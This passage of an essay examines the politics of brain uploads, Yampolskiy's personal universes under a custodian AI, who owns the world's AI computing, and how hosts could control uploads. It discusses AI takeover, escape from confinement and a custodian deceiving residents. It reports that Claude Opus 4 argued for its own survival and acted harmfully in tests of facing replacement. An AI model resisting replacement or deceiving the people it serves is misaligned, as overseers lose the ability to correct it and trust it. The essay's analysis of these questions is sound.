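Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale, and that families and firms manage it better than nations do. A group that keeps replacing its workers with copies of one saved person loses much of what they learn on the job, and nobody knows how to merge several specialists back into one mind. Property, contracts and trade would give uploads most of the same benefits as shared values, because an upload could agree before being copied that the copy would stop running when it could no longer pay. He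 does expect teams of copies of one highly trained worker to coordinate somewhat better than teams do now.

This reply is more convincing about economies than about coups, because a few thousand people who trusted one another completely could seize a data centre without persuading the rest of civilisation to share their values.

Shulman's method doesn't determine whom the copies would be loyal to. An ambitious upload could fill the police with copies of herself, but a biological owner could also search for someone devoted to him and copy that person. Shulman says such a police force could enforce a liberal constitution or an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Caplan's slaves and Shulman's superorganisms could share one data centre, with a million copies of one person guarding everyone else. An owner could also run the nine-o'clock lawyer without her agreement. A copy that wakes up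 rested, works for fifty minutes and disappears has little time to plan an escape, particularly if it doesn't know how soon it will end.

### From fast thinking to physical control

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* goes further than Shulman. It calls Hanson too optimistic in expecting biological people to live on investment income. The essay argues that very fast and clever uploads "should figure out a way" to take that income, and that biological people would then die out unless uploads chose to support them. It doesn't explain how uploads would take the income.

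Caplan made a similar point against Hanson with a simple calculation. Suppose each generation of uploads has a 0.5% chance of seizing biological people's property. The chance that at least one of n generations does so is 1 − 0.995^n. Uploads running a thousand times faster than biological people live through a thousand years in one calendar year. If a generation lasts ten years, a hundred generations pass in that year and the chance of a seizure is about 39%, close to Caplan's figure of around 40%. If a generation lasts 25 years, the chance is about 18%. The 0.5% is invented, and the formula assumes that each generation is as likely to revolt as the one before, even if the legal order has already survived fifty generations.

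Caplan doesn't think this revolt would happen, because he expects uploads to be docile. After a public debate with Hanson that October, he reported on Econlib that Hanson saw a 30% chance of uploads exterminating humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson commented on the post that he had meant to say 30% at most.

Thinking faster helps uploads only if they can use the extra time. If an owner needed ten minutes to reach a power switch, uploads running a thousand times faster would experience about a week in which to respond. They might use it to break into another data centre or persuade a guard to leave the switch alone, though the guard would still think at his usual pace. If they had no network connection and no machines to operate, they could only talk.

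In Hanson's economy, however, uploads do nearly all the work, which would presumably include running networks, robots and power stations. Caplan compares biological people in that economy to General Motors shareholders, who don't feel dominated by the workers who assemble the cars. Hanson replied in the comments on one of Caplan's posts that shareholders often have little real control over public companies. GM's shareholders can call on police who don't work for GM, but if uploads also staffed the police, legal title might give the owners very little protection in a dispute.

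Uploads in these jobs could bargain without taking over anything. In a discussion under *3. Uploading*, its author argued that a complex society can't tolerate even a small number of angry people with technical skills, because sabotage does too much damage. A reader answered that troublemakers among uploads "can just be powered down, or at least copied less often". Who is right depends on whether the people who control the uploads' power need the troublemakers to keep essential systems running. Armed outsiders could also threaten uploads. The Scientific American essay notes that a few large bombs could destroy uploads who all lived in a handful of cities.

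Eckersley and Sandberg's *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) ties much of the danger to computer security. A group of uploads that could steal processor time could grow without earning anything. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processor time, but more of a threat to international stability if theft is easy. They tentatively lean towards thinking computers can be secure enough, and so favour open research. They also think it would be safer for uploads to arrive sooner, while processors are slower, because the effects would be more gradual.

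Poor security would make uploads both more dangerous and easier to attack. The same kind of break-in that let one group seize a data centre could let another steal the uploads running there. Good security would protect uploads from theft, but it would also strengthen their current host's control over them.

### Whether the first uploads would share

Some people who fear that AI will kill everyone hope that uploads could help prevent it. They argue that an upload of a decent person would keep that person's values, whereas nobody yet knows how to give a very powerful AI values that anyone can rely on. They would start by uploading a group of more than ten carefully chosen people and perhaps eventually upload everyone. If a few of them turned out to be dangerous, the rest would band together to restrain them, as people do now.

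Critics of this plan ask why the first group, once in power, would upload anybody else. Supporters can say what they would do in that position, but they can't guarantee that they would be in it. Even well-intentioned people might fill the second batch with friends and others who think like them. Choosing the first group for wisdom would also cause trouble, because a selection committee looking for skilled philosophers would probably pick a much higher proportion of atheists than the general population contains, and religious people could reasonably object.

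An upload would probably want to protect the biological person it came from, but a destructive scan leaves no such person. Everyone else would depend on the general goodwill of the first uploads. Critics also worry about people who run stolen copies on private servers, where nobody else can see what happens. These copies couldn't strike or riot when a government ignored them, as citizens with bodies can, so officials might gradually lose interest in protecting them. Supporters reply that surveillance might be easier in a society of uploads, and that people would plan much more carefully once uploading was close.

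*3. Uploading* presents a more pessimistic view of banding together. People can restrain a bully who is roughly as capable as they are, but early uploads might learn to improve their own minds, and whoever did so fastest could dominate the rest. In the essay's example, you have raised your IQ to 1,000 while somebody with Stalin's morals has reached 10,000. According to the essay, luxurious virtual palaces probably would not satisfy such a person, since dictators want to impose their will on others and rarely retire.

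The essay proposes that all copies of one original person should share a single vote, so that nobody could win an election by copying themselves. To enforce such rules, it calls for a legal system run by AI at least twice as intelligent as the most intelligent upload. People would then have to work out how to make that AI trustworthy, a problem that supporters hoped uploading would let them avoid.

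### When AI does the work better

Most of these predictions assume that uploads would be cheap and fast, and that no other machine could do their jobs. Probably none of this would be true of early uploads. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that each would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, or at least about $175 million a year, and run at no more than about five times human speed. The ten minutes an owner needs to reach the switch would feel like at most about fifty minutes to such an upload, rather than the week it would feel like to a much faster one.

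According to the memo, emulations will probably cost orders of magnitude more than AI for the same amount of thinking and will probably never compete with it. At that price, nobody would enslave an uploaded lawyer to draft contracts. If that is right, even much cheaper hardware wouldn't restore Caplan's profit motive, because AI would get cheaper too. Shulman's superorganisms wouldn't outgrow their rivals either, since a rival could use AI.

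A host might still harm uploads to get revenge, extract secrets or have somebody to bully. A host with capable AI wouldn't need uploads to guard the building or run the power station, so their best hope of overthrowing the host would be an AI that took their side.

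## Yampolskiy's personal universes under one custodian AI

An AI that sided with uploaded people could also run the physical world for them from the start. In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed an arrangement like this so that very capable AI could serve billions of people who want incompatible things.

Yampolskiy divides this problem into three tasks: learning what each person values, combining those values in a way that everyone can accept, and building an AI that acts on the result. He thinks combining them is the hardest task, and probably impossible without sacrificing somebody's interests. Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Suppose three neighbours disagree about what an AI should do with a valley. The first would most like a forest, then a city, then a data centre. The second would most like a city, then a data centre, then a forest.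 The third would most like a data centre, then a forest, then a city. Two of the three prefer a forest to a city, two prefer a city to a data centre, and two prefer a data centre to a forest, so whichever the AI chooses, a majority would prefer something else.

Yampolskiy would give each person a simulated universe instead of trying to combine everyone's values. An AI would fit each universe to its resident's values and adjust it as those values changed. People could enter as uploads, or keep their living bodies and experience the simulation through their senses while robots fed and cleaned them. A resident could be a king, a slave, or the one selfish person in a world of altruists. Residents could visit one another, or share a universe if they agreed on values that suited them both, and they could "divorce" if they fell out.

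Yampolskiy quotes a 2013 essay by the writer Daniel Faggella on who would control the physical world. Faggella argues that a person with complete freedom in the physical world would control surroundings that other people also live in, whereas everybody could have complete freedom at once in separate virtual worlds. He therefore expects a "Singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a single power with no rival, to rule the physical world while "a great sea of individual consciousnesses in the virtual world" exists alongside it. The Singleton would "keep our computational substrates safe from harm and eliminate competition or danger" outside. A custodian AI is a single system in this role, which guards and runs the physical world on behalf of uploads.

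The proposal assumes that somebody has found a reliable way to learn people's values and express them in software. It also assumes that the AI is aligned, meaning that it pursues those values and won't tamper with residents to make them report that they are happy. Yampolskiy leaves securing the computers and sharing out resources among the universes for later work. In the *Roman Yampolskiy* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called "substrate alignment" the only thing left to solve. But solving it would mean making the custodian trustworthy, and everyone's safety would depend on that.

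### What a simulation can and can't supply

Yampolskiy told Fridman that two religions fighting over one holy site could each have a virtual copy. A copy would suit a pilgrim who wants to pray there in peace at dawn, which is an experience-directed want, but not one who believes that a prophet stood on that particular stone. The second pilgrim's want is world-directed, like the cellist's wish for his grandchildren to be safe.

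One way to tell the two kinds of want apart is to imagine the person later learning the truth. A stamp collector might not mind learning that the stamps were virtual, and Ziesche and Yampolskiy, in *Mapping the potential AI-driven virtual hyper-personalised ikigai universe*, see no significant difference between collecting real stamps and virtual items. A mathematician would mind more. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who imagines beings in simulated paradises getting anything they ask for, including a proof of P≠NP, the famous conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than their answers are to check. If the conjecture is false, no proof exists, and an AI could give the mathematician only the feeling of having found one.

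Philosophers have discussed this since Robert Nozick described his "experience machine" about fifty years ago. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, David Chalmers described it as a device that gives you pre-programmed experiences of a wonderful life, perhaps as the world's greatest mathematician. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 77% of 1,642 philosophers refused or leaned against entering, and 13% leaned towards entering. The survey's editors wrote in PhilPeople's *Editors' thoughts* that they should perhaps have asked what was rational instead. A personal universe is also more attractive than Nozick's machine, since residents make their own choices and can invite real friends. Even so, the result suggests that many people value things in the world beyond their own experiences and would not trade them for pleasant experiences.

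An article on Emerj, Faggella's site about AI, predicts that people who now say they would never live this way will change their minds, as people did about earlier technologies. They may well do so, but if someone who cared about real forests learns to be happy with simulated ones, that doesn't help the real forests.

### Three residents

Yampolskiy calls his arrangement "strictly superior" to a single compromise for everyone except people who want others to be worse served. A simple formula helps to test this claim:

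V = e(s) + w(b)

V is how well a resident's life goes by her own values, s is what happens in her simulated universe, and b is what happens everywhere else. The function e measures how far s meets her experience-directed values, and w measures how far b meets her world-directed ones. Real values don't add up so neatly. The difficulty is that the custodian can choose a different s for every resident, but there is only one physical world, so the physical part of b is the same for everybody.

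A traveller might want a rich life of experience, a conservationist might want real forests and real strangers to flourish, and a ruler might want power over other people.

| Resident | Knows the universe is simulated | Has forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Conservationist | Satisfied only if the custodian really looks after forests and strangers | Deceived, unless the custodian really looks after them |
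| Ruler | In conflict with the others, unless pretend subjects are enough for him | Deceived, but harmless to real people |

A personal universe would suit the traveller very well. Ziesche and Yampolskiy imagine nature walks on which she could zoom in on tiny insects, listen to bats or see the whole forest from above. If she also wants somebody to love her, a character that feels nothing would not satisfy that wish, but she could share her universe with another resident and accept some compromise.

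The conservationist can enjoy the same walk, but it does nothing for the forests she cares about, and the simulation wouldn't necessarily let her help anyone. Ziesche and Yampolskiy are concerned with ikigai, a Japanese term for a reason to live, and they cite a questionnaire that measures it partly by whether people think someone needs them. In a personal universe, artificial characters would make each resident feel as needed as they want to feel, so the conservationist could get a perfect score without having helped any real person.

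She is also a counterexample to Yampolskiy's claim, because she doesn't want anyone to be worse off. Under an ordinary compromise, people who agreed with her might have saved a third of the forests. Under the new arrangement, the custodian might cover all the forests with solar panels to keep the computers running. She would be better off only if its instructions protected at least as much forest as the compromise did. People would still have to settle the argument about the valley to write those instructions.

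The ruler might be content with a palace full of pretend subjects, but if he wants real people to obey him, the custodian has to deceive him or hold him back. Volunteers would not give him the kind of power he wants, because the divorce option would let them leave whenever they liked. Yampolskiy acknowledges that people with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other universes or the physical world, and his claim that personal universes are superior excludes anyone who wants others to be worse served.

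The custodian could also create conscious subjects for the ruler to mistreat. Ziesche and Yampolskiy say nobody may harm characters who can feel, and Yampolskiy told Fridman he didn't want a video game in which children are literally tortured. So residents could not do whatever they liked in their own universes. Somebody would have to decide which characters can feel and what counts as harming them, and inspect every universe.

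### Forgetting that the world is simulated

Yampolskiy thinks residents should probably forget, by some technical means, that they live in a simulation. He wants to protect them from solipsism syndrome, a feeling that nothing outside one's own mind is real. In james oofou's *What life will be like for humans if aligned ASI is created* (2025), the other inhabitants of a resident's world feel nothing. The artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human, hides this from the resident because knowing it might cheapen the experience.

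Yampolskiy asked Fridman what difference it makes whether a world is real if you can't tell. It may make very little difference to the traveller's enjoyment, but a resident who doesn't know she runs on a computer can't ask for a backup, complain about the operator or demand to leave. Her world might have newspapers, courts and elections, but none would have any power over the custodian. If the custodian ran her universe at half speed, she wouldn't notice, because every clock in it would slow down with her.

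She might have agreed to all this beforehand, but the version of her living in the universe might not have. Suppose an upload saves a backup in January and agrees in March to move into a personal universe and forget that it is simulated. Nobody knows how to erase only the relevant memories, so the easiest method is to start the January backup inside the new universe, even though that version of her never agreed to the move.

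Temporary forgetting would be safer. Seth Herd, commenting on oofou's essay, expects people to block the memory for some adventures and keep it for others. Yampolskiy also suggests taking residents out of the simulation, showing them a recording of themselves inside it and asking their opinion. If everyone woke once a year with all their memories and decided whether to go back, they would have regular chances to object. But the custodian would wake them, play the recording and count the answers. After an unfavorable answer, it could load an earlier saved copy of that resident and ask again.

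Forgetting would also make the physical world safer, since the ruler won't try to break into computers he doesn't know exist. A custodian guarding against sabotage would therefore have reason to make the forgetting permanent, but then nobody inside could correct the custodian.

### Who would instruct the custodian

Yampolskiy told Fridman that, with personal universes, eight billion people would not have to agree on anything, but they would still have to agree on the custodian's instructions or live under somebody else's. Those instructions would have to cover how much land the computers may occupy, whether residents may have children or copy themselves, and what the custodian should do with the rest of the solar system. Whoever builds the custodian, most likely a company or a state, would make these decisions first.

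Residents would have trouble changing those answers later. Letting them amend the instructions by voting would give the ruler a good reason to stay in politics and perhaps to make copies of himself who could vote. But if nobody could amend the instructions, a mistake would last as long as the machines did. Yampolskiy proposes several ways to measure satisfaction, including feedback after a resident has tried other people's universes. All of them measure the quality of the simulation, so the traveller could truthfully give her universe full marks while the custodian cut down the last forest. Yampolskiy adds that such measures are notoriously hard to design and easy to abuse.

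According to Yampolskiy, if the AI running a personal universe failed, it would harm only that universe and its inhabitants. This is an advantage over one AI that runs everybody's life directly. But all the universes would run on machines that the custodian controls, so a failure of the custodian could destroy them all.

The custodian would also have to divide computing power. Suppose a thousand residents have equal shares, and one of them makes 999 copies of herself. If the custodian gives every mind an equal share, she and her copies get just over half the total, and everyone else's share falls by about half. If it gives every original person an equal share, the others lose nothing, but she and her copies have to split one share a thousand ways and may have to run extremely slowly. A rule against copying would avoid both results, but she couldn't make the copies she wants.

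People also disagree about copying themselves. Oofou thinks that someone about to make copies should expect to wake up as one of them at random. Ten equally good lives would then be worth no more to that person than one, so they should use all their allotted computing power for the best single life. Dagon, a commenter, replied that every copy is equally that person and that chance isn't involved. Herd wants many copies because he enjoys other people's happiness and understands his own happiness best.

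Equal shares of computing would not make residents equally satisfied either. Ziesche and Yampolskiy expect some residents to spend their time studying the physics, biology and history of invented worlds. Those worlds would have to stay consistent no matter how closely residents examined them, which would probably take far more computing than simulating a quiet beach.

Yampolskiy cites an estimate by Bostrom that our supercluster of galaxies has enough energy for trillions of simulated universes, which is more than enough for eight billion residents to have one each. But if every resident made one copy of themselves, and the population kept doubling this way, it would pass a trillion at the seventh doubling.

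### People who stay outside

Some people would refuse to enter, probably including many of those who care most about the physical world. They could be useful to the residents because they wouldn't depend on the custodian's machines to see and hear. They could visit the power stations, check whether the forests were still standing, and perhaps hold keys that the custodian would need to change its own instructions.

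But Faggella's Singleton is supposed to eliminate competition and danger, and people with tools and vehicles near a data centre are a danger to it. A custodian that took this job literally would take away their tools and vehicles. Yampolskiy told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that a group of humans can control one human because everybody has roughly the same power and intelligence, but that this won't work against something a million times smarter. When the host asked why a few people in control of AI would care about anyone else, Yampolskiy answered that they would need an audience to impress with their wealth. Even if he is right about them, a custodian AI might not need an audience.

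People with living bodies could also move between the virtual and physical worlds. Ziesche and Yampolskiy recommend balancing online and offline life, mainly for exercise, diet and sleep. Someone who came out every evening would also notice if the forest had gone. Most uploads would have no living original to check the physical world for them. Even if the scan left the original alive, oofou argues that the upload's creator should end that person's life, because reality is worse than a personal utopia and brings down the average. A commenter, "speaking as the biological continuation", said they would not want this.

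### How much safer the physical world would be

The best argument for the arrangement is that far fewer people would be fighting over the physical world. Yampolskiy says it "should be easier to secure" once most people, with their complicated preferences, have left it. People now fight wars over farmland, oil and holy places, and steal cars and jewellery. The traveller could have all of these in her universe without taking them from anyone. If nine people in ten were like her, there would also be about ten times as much of the physical world for each person who still cared about it, and the conservationist might get most of her forests.

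This argument is strong when applied to theft and ordinary war, but weaker when applied to the ruler and other people who want what only the physical world can give them. Such people would make up a larger share of those still competing, and one small group with capable AI might be enough to seize the computers. They would also have more to gain, because whoever controlled those machines would control almost everyone alive. Faggella himself later predicted, in Emerj's *Substrate Monopoly*, that all competition between the world's most powerful nations and organisations for the rest of the century will be about control of computing.

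Giving each resident a personal AI could also bring rivalry back. If the conservationist's AI shared her values, it would try to protect real forests, and the ruler's would try to find him real subjects. Yampolskiy advises against letting the universes compete, because even the custodian might not be able to resolve conflicts between other superintelligent systems. To prevent such conflicts, the custodian would have to confine each AI to its own universe. But Yampolskiy said on The Great Simplification that he had predicted in a 2012 publication that AI would escape any confinement.

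He also no longer thinks anyone could build a custodian they could trust. In September 2026, he told the same podcast that controlling general superintelligence is impossible and called for a permanent ban on creating it. He still expects virtual worlds to give people plenty to do if they no longer have to work. But under such a ban, people would have to use narrower AI to run those worlds, and other people would still guard the computers.

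## Companies and states that own the computers

If nobody builds a custodian AI that people can trust, companies and governments will go on guarding the computers. Daniel Faggella, who predicted the "Singleton" discussed in the last section, has also tried to work out which of them would end up in charge. In *Substrate Monopoly*, an undated Emerj article that refers to events of 2023, he argues that people will come to do nearly everything in virtual worlds generated by AI. He calls the machines that house both their experiences and the AI the "computational substrate", and writes that whoever controls it "effectively controls human destiny".

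Faggella was thinking of people with bodies, who can take off a headset and go for a walk. His claim fits uploads better, because they could not leave the virtual world.

### Five kinds of contender

| Contender | What Faggella thinks it has | What he thinks it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of chips and data centres | Hardware that everybody needs | User data, and any use for the hardware except withholding it |
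| Developers of the most advanced AI | Scarce talent and models that cost a lot to build | A lasting lead over free models, and often users of their own |
| End-user companies such as Apple, Google and Meta | Users, money and political influence | Full control, unless they also own AI or hardware |
| Governments | Armies, surveillance and the law | AI talent and speed |
| Intergovernmental bodies such as the UN | A place where worried states could agree on rules | Members who agree, and independence from the strongest states |

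Faggella expects the end-user companies to gain the most. His example is Apple, which can make other companies accept its terms if they want to reach iPhone owners.

This ranking makes sense for customers who can choose between products, but less sense for uploads, because a company with an excellent virtual world and millions of residents could lose them all in an afternoon if it rented its machines from someone else. Faggella counts it as a weakness that hardware suppliers can do little with their machines except threaten to withhold them, but that power would matter most to an upload.

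Faggella probably also underrates governments. A state with little AI talent could still control uploads by sending police into a data centre to order the staff to keep working. He does think a defence agency might take over an AI developer, most likely through a contract the developer couldn't refuse.

### How long a host's rules could last

Holden Karnofsky's essay on digital people gives a reason to care who first controls their virtual environments. Rulers today grow old, and their successors change things. In a virtual environment, nobody needs to age and nothing needs to wear out, so an operator who blocked or reset every unwelcome change could keep the same rules in force indefinitely. Karnofsky also imagines a danger from inside, in which residents form their own government and its leader stays in power for good by getting access to the source code or sending robots to alter the server.

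The same methods could protect people. Software could make it impossible for one resident to hit another, or prevent any dictator from taking office. Karnofsky thinks the outcome could be very good or very bad, and that it might depend on how people set up the first such societies.

People outside could still destroy, hack or reprogram the server. Karnofsky answers that, after a long expansion into space, it might be light years from anyone who wanted to. Until then, fixed rules would last only as long as somebody kept replacing worn-out chips and paying for power. If a company rented its machines, rules written to last a thousand years could end as soon as it lost its lease.

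### Who owns the chips

No company has a monopoly on computing today. The research institute Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI computing power from company accounts, analysts' figures and its own study of data centres. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google holds about a quarter of the total, equal to about five million H100 chips. That would run 250 uploads at the earlier estimate of 20,000 chips each. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing they rented abroad.

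These shares could change quickly, because total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). But the same five companies are doing much of the buying. Their capital spending was $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than double that of a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

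Faggella doubted that end-user companies could dominate without AI or hardware of their own. Google, Meta and Amazon now have both. The Russian trade site ServerNews reports in *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* that five of the six largest AI companies control at least two of the industry's three main ingredients (chips, data-centre capacity and models). So the companies he favoured are doing well, but partly because they bought hardware, which he thought mattered less.

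Companies that use AI chips often don't own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in December 2025 and Anthropic 1.2 million, though both rent nearly all of their hardware. Outside investors may also own part of a data centre, or its chips may be collateral for a loan, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. An upload might therefore pay a hosting company that rents from a cloud company, whose lender could take the chips if the cloud company missed its payments.

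OpenAI rents computers from several suppliers, but it has some influence over them because it has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026 and they don't want to lose its business. A single upload paying $20,000 a year would have no such influence over the owner of the computers it runs on, although a few million uploads acting together might.

### Other ways to cut somebody off

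Someone who owned every data centre would still need replacement chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, whichever company designs them, and governments can block their sale. Nvidia's official exports to China paused after the United States tightened its controls on the H20, a chip made for that market. According to Epoch AI, Huawei then overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing, at least on paper.

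Electricity is harder to stockpile than chips. A data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, so an early upload running on 20,000 H100s might need 28 megawatts. Whoever runs the local grid could cut off that power without entering the building.

A host may also depend on an account with another company. AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026) describes how Snowflake, a data company, had to withdraw AI models from its platform in April because their developers were retiring them. A hosting company in that position might be unable to keep its residents even if it wanted to.

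State authority covers all of these at once. More than 70% of AI computing power is physically in the United States, and GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* says the United States and China together control 90%. An upload could choose among five American hosts and still live under one government. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this government has already used its power over a single AI product, pulling Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The "monopoly" in Faggella's title may therefore describe states better than companies.

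### Parler and the prosecutor

No uploaded person has ever lost a host, so cases in which ordinary customers lost service can serve only as analogies.

In January 2021, days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol, Amazon told the social network Parler that it would suspend Parler's hosting account in a little over a day. Amazon said it had reported 98 posts that encouraged violence, and that Parler had no effective way of removing them. Parler sued, claiming that its contract entitled it to thirty days' notice and that Amazon was favouring Twitter, which carried similar material. Amazon replied that the contract allowed it to immediately suspend a customer who broke the rules. A federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler came back on a smaller host about five weeks after the suspension.

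Amazon may well have been right about the posts on Parler, but it acted before any court had heard the case, and Google and Apple removed Parler's app from their stores in the same few days. Amazon did offer to preserve Parler's data so that the company could move to another host. An upload that was shut down would need the same protection, because it could be restarted if its data were preserved and would die if they were not.

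The other dispute concerns Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom the United States sanctioned in February 2025. That May, the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

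Both accounts could be true, because the court could have kept its service while one man lost his. Neither account establishes who decided to disconnect him. If something similar happened to an upload, her host could truthfully say it was still serving her community, even though she was no longer running.

### What happens to retired AI models

AI companies regularly switch off software that some people think might have interests of its own. Anthropic's customers reach its Claude models through servers that the company controls or rents. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. The notice gives customers time to switch to another model. Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 June 2026 and retired it on 5 August.

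Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and Anthropic could use them to run the model again. The company also promised to interview each model about its development and use and to record any preferences about future models, but it did not commit to acting on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to particular models, and Anthropic took steps to do both.

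Anthropic later went further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It also gave the model a place to publish essays, after Opus 3 asked in its interview for a way to share its thoughts. The company made no such promise for other models because the cost rises roughly in line with the number it keeps running. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's constitution for Claude repeats the pledge to keep weights.

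The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised Anthropic's original pledge for going further than anything he had seen from other AI labs, and wanted more ways to keep old models in use. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* calls the pledge a good precedent that probably does little for the models directly. The equivalent for an upload would be a host that promised to keep her file without promising to run it again, and even that promise would end if the host went bankrupt. The analogy is loose, because a model's weights don't include its conversations with users, whereas an upload's file would include her memories up to the moment she stopped running.

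Public pressure can delay the retirement of an AI model. After users protested, OpenAI reversed a plan to withdraw its model GPT-4o, but it removed the model from ChatGPT six months later, AI Central reports. Uploads with friends in the physical world might win a similar delay before being shut down.

Anthropic's pledge was partly a safety measure. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement. It preferred ethical means, but when none were available it did things that Anthropic considered harmful. Anthropic wants to make retirement less alarming and to train models to view it more positively. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) objects to how AI labs retire models. She says that newer Claude models mind retirement less than older ones did, and suspects that they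 are adapting to an unhealthy relationship with the company. What a model says about itself is weak evidence of what it feels, if it feels anything. But a host whose uploads dreaded deletion could likewise either change its policy or edit the uploads to dread it less, and editing them might be cheaper.

### What a captive resident would pay

Most hosts would have more reason to overcharge an upload than to delete her. How much they could overcharge depends on how hard it would be for her to leave.

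Suppose, with invented figures, that a retired upload costs her host $20,000 a year to run. The cheapest rival has less efficient machines and would charge $22,000. Moving would cost her $50,000 once, to transfer her file, adapt it to the rival's hardware and rebuild her surroundings. Her savings earn 4% after inflation, so spending $50,000 on a move would cost her $2,000 a year in lost income for ever. The most her host can charge before she does better by leaving is

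P = R + r × M = $22,000 + 0.04 × $50,000 = $24,000

where R is the rival's yearly price, r is the return on her savings and M is the cost of moving. Her host makes $4,000 a year above its costs. Half of this comes from running her more cheaply than the rival could, and the other half comes from the cost of moving.

If she had saved $500,000, just enough to live for ever on $20,000 a year, the higher price would use up her money in about 46 years. The host could charge even more if she expected to have to move again. If the rival planned to close after ten years, she would have to recover her $50,000 within that time, and her present host could charge about $28,200.

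A shortage of chips would let her host charge more even if its own costs stayed the same. The price of a one-year H100 rental rose 60% in a year, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. If the rival's price rose by 60%, to $35,200, her host could charge $37,200 for running her on chips it had bought years earlier. Suppliers are also demanding longer contracts and larger down payments, which would make moving harder. Epoch AI thinks the leading AI labs may take a much larger share of the world's computing within a few years, and uploads would be bidding against them.

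A host can charge even more if its rival's service is worse. If our upload would pay an extra $5,000 a year to avoid the rival's poorer service, her host could charge $29,000 instead of $24,000. The television comedy *Upload* makes this difference in quality part of its plot (Bhargava). Nathan lives in a luxurious digital afterlife that his girlfriend pays for, and she threatens to delete his account when he displeases her. His mother takes his stored mind on a hard disk to try hosts she can afford, but none is as good. Poorer residents of the same afterlife freeze when their monthly data runs out, and even thinking can use it up. The series is satire, but it shows that a resident may be captive to whoever pays the bill as well as to the host.

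All these limits assume she can leave. If the host can stop her from leaving, the rival's price no longer matters, and the host can demand everything she owns and whatever her family will pay to keep her running.

### What might hold a host back

Competition among several hosts would keep R low, especially if they used compatible file formats and had to release any resident who asked. According to the same Hindustan Times article, Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer. He later told one of his teams that Google had cut its computing in favour of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. Shazeer could leave on his own, but an upload would need her host to send her file and another host to have room for her. In a shortage, the only host with room might be a bad one. Some startups have signed with suppliers that lack proper security because they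 could find nothing better, and thieves could copy an upload whose host had poor security.

An uploaded person could keep a backup with a second host, which would start it if she stopped checking in. Her first host would then gain less by deleting her. But the first host controls her connection, and if it can read her memory, it can find her password and send the check-ins itself. If it let her go silent, the backup would wake up free, but the original might still be under the first host's control. Each extra backup also gives thieves another copy to steal and lets one more company start her whenever it likes.

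Owning her own chips would protect her from rent increases. Large companies are already moving toward owning theirs, and Google now sells its chips for use in customers' own data centres, including Anthropic's, according to ServerNews. Few individuals could afford 20,000 chips. Even if the hardware became cheap enough to keep at home, an upload could not physically guard it herself. A group of uploads might buy a building together and hire guards or use robots to protect it, but they would have to trust whoever commanded them.

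Encrypted computing could keep a host from reading an uploaded person's mind. For example, to have a stranger add 5 and 8 without learning either number, you can add a secret 100 to each and hand over 105 and 108. The stranger returns 213, and you subtract 200 to get 13. Fully homomorphic encryption uses much stronger mathematics to allow any calculation on hidden data, so in principle a host could run a mind it couldn't read. Current methods typically slow a calculation by a factor of thousands or more. Even if the slowdown were only a thousandfold, running an early upload at normal speed would take 20 million H100s, about the world's stock at the end of 2025.

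Someone outside would also have to hold the key, to decrypt what she said and encrypt what she heard. The host would keep every power that doesn't depend on reading her mind. It could still rewind her, for example, by loading an old encrypted file. Chips with a sealed area for private data are far faster, but she would have to trust their maker, and researchers with physical access to the machines have repeatedly broken into such areas.

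Public ownership would remove the profit motive for overcharging uploaded people, but it would be expensive. GZERO Media cites an estimate that European independence in cloud computing and AI would cost close to $600 billion over ten years, not including the cost of housing uploads. A government that owned the data centre would control both its power switch and the police, and the next government might decide that different people deserved to run. Emerj's article suggests giving international bodies a larger role, perhaps with a worldwide public veto over their decisions, though Faggella himself calls such ideas utopian.

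In a cooperative, the residents would own the host and elect its managers. They would have little reason to raise the price, since they would be charging themselves. But a majority could vote to slow down an unpopular minority, whose members would find it as hard to leave as residents of any other host would. The managers would also need a few people or machines with physical access to the chips, and a vote to dismiss them would work only if they agreed to go.

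## What the law would let an uploaded person own

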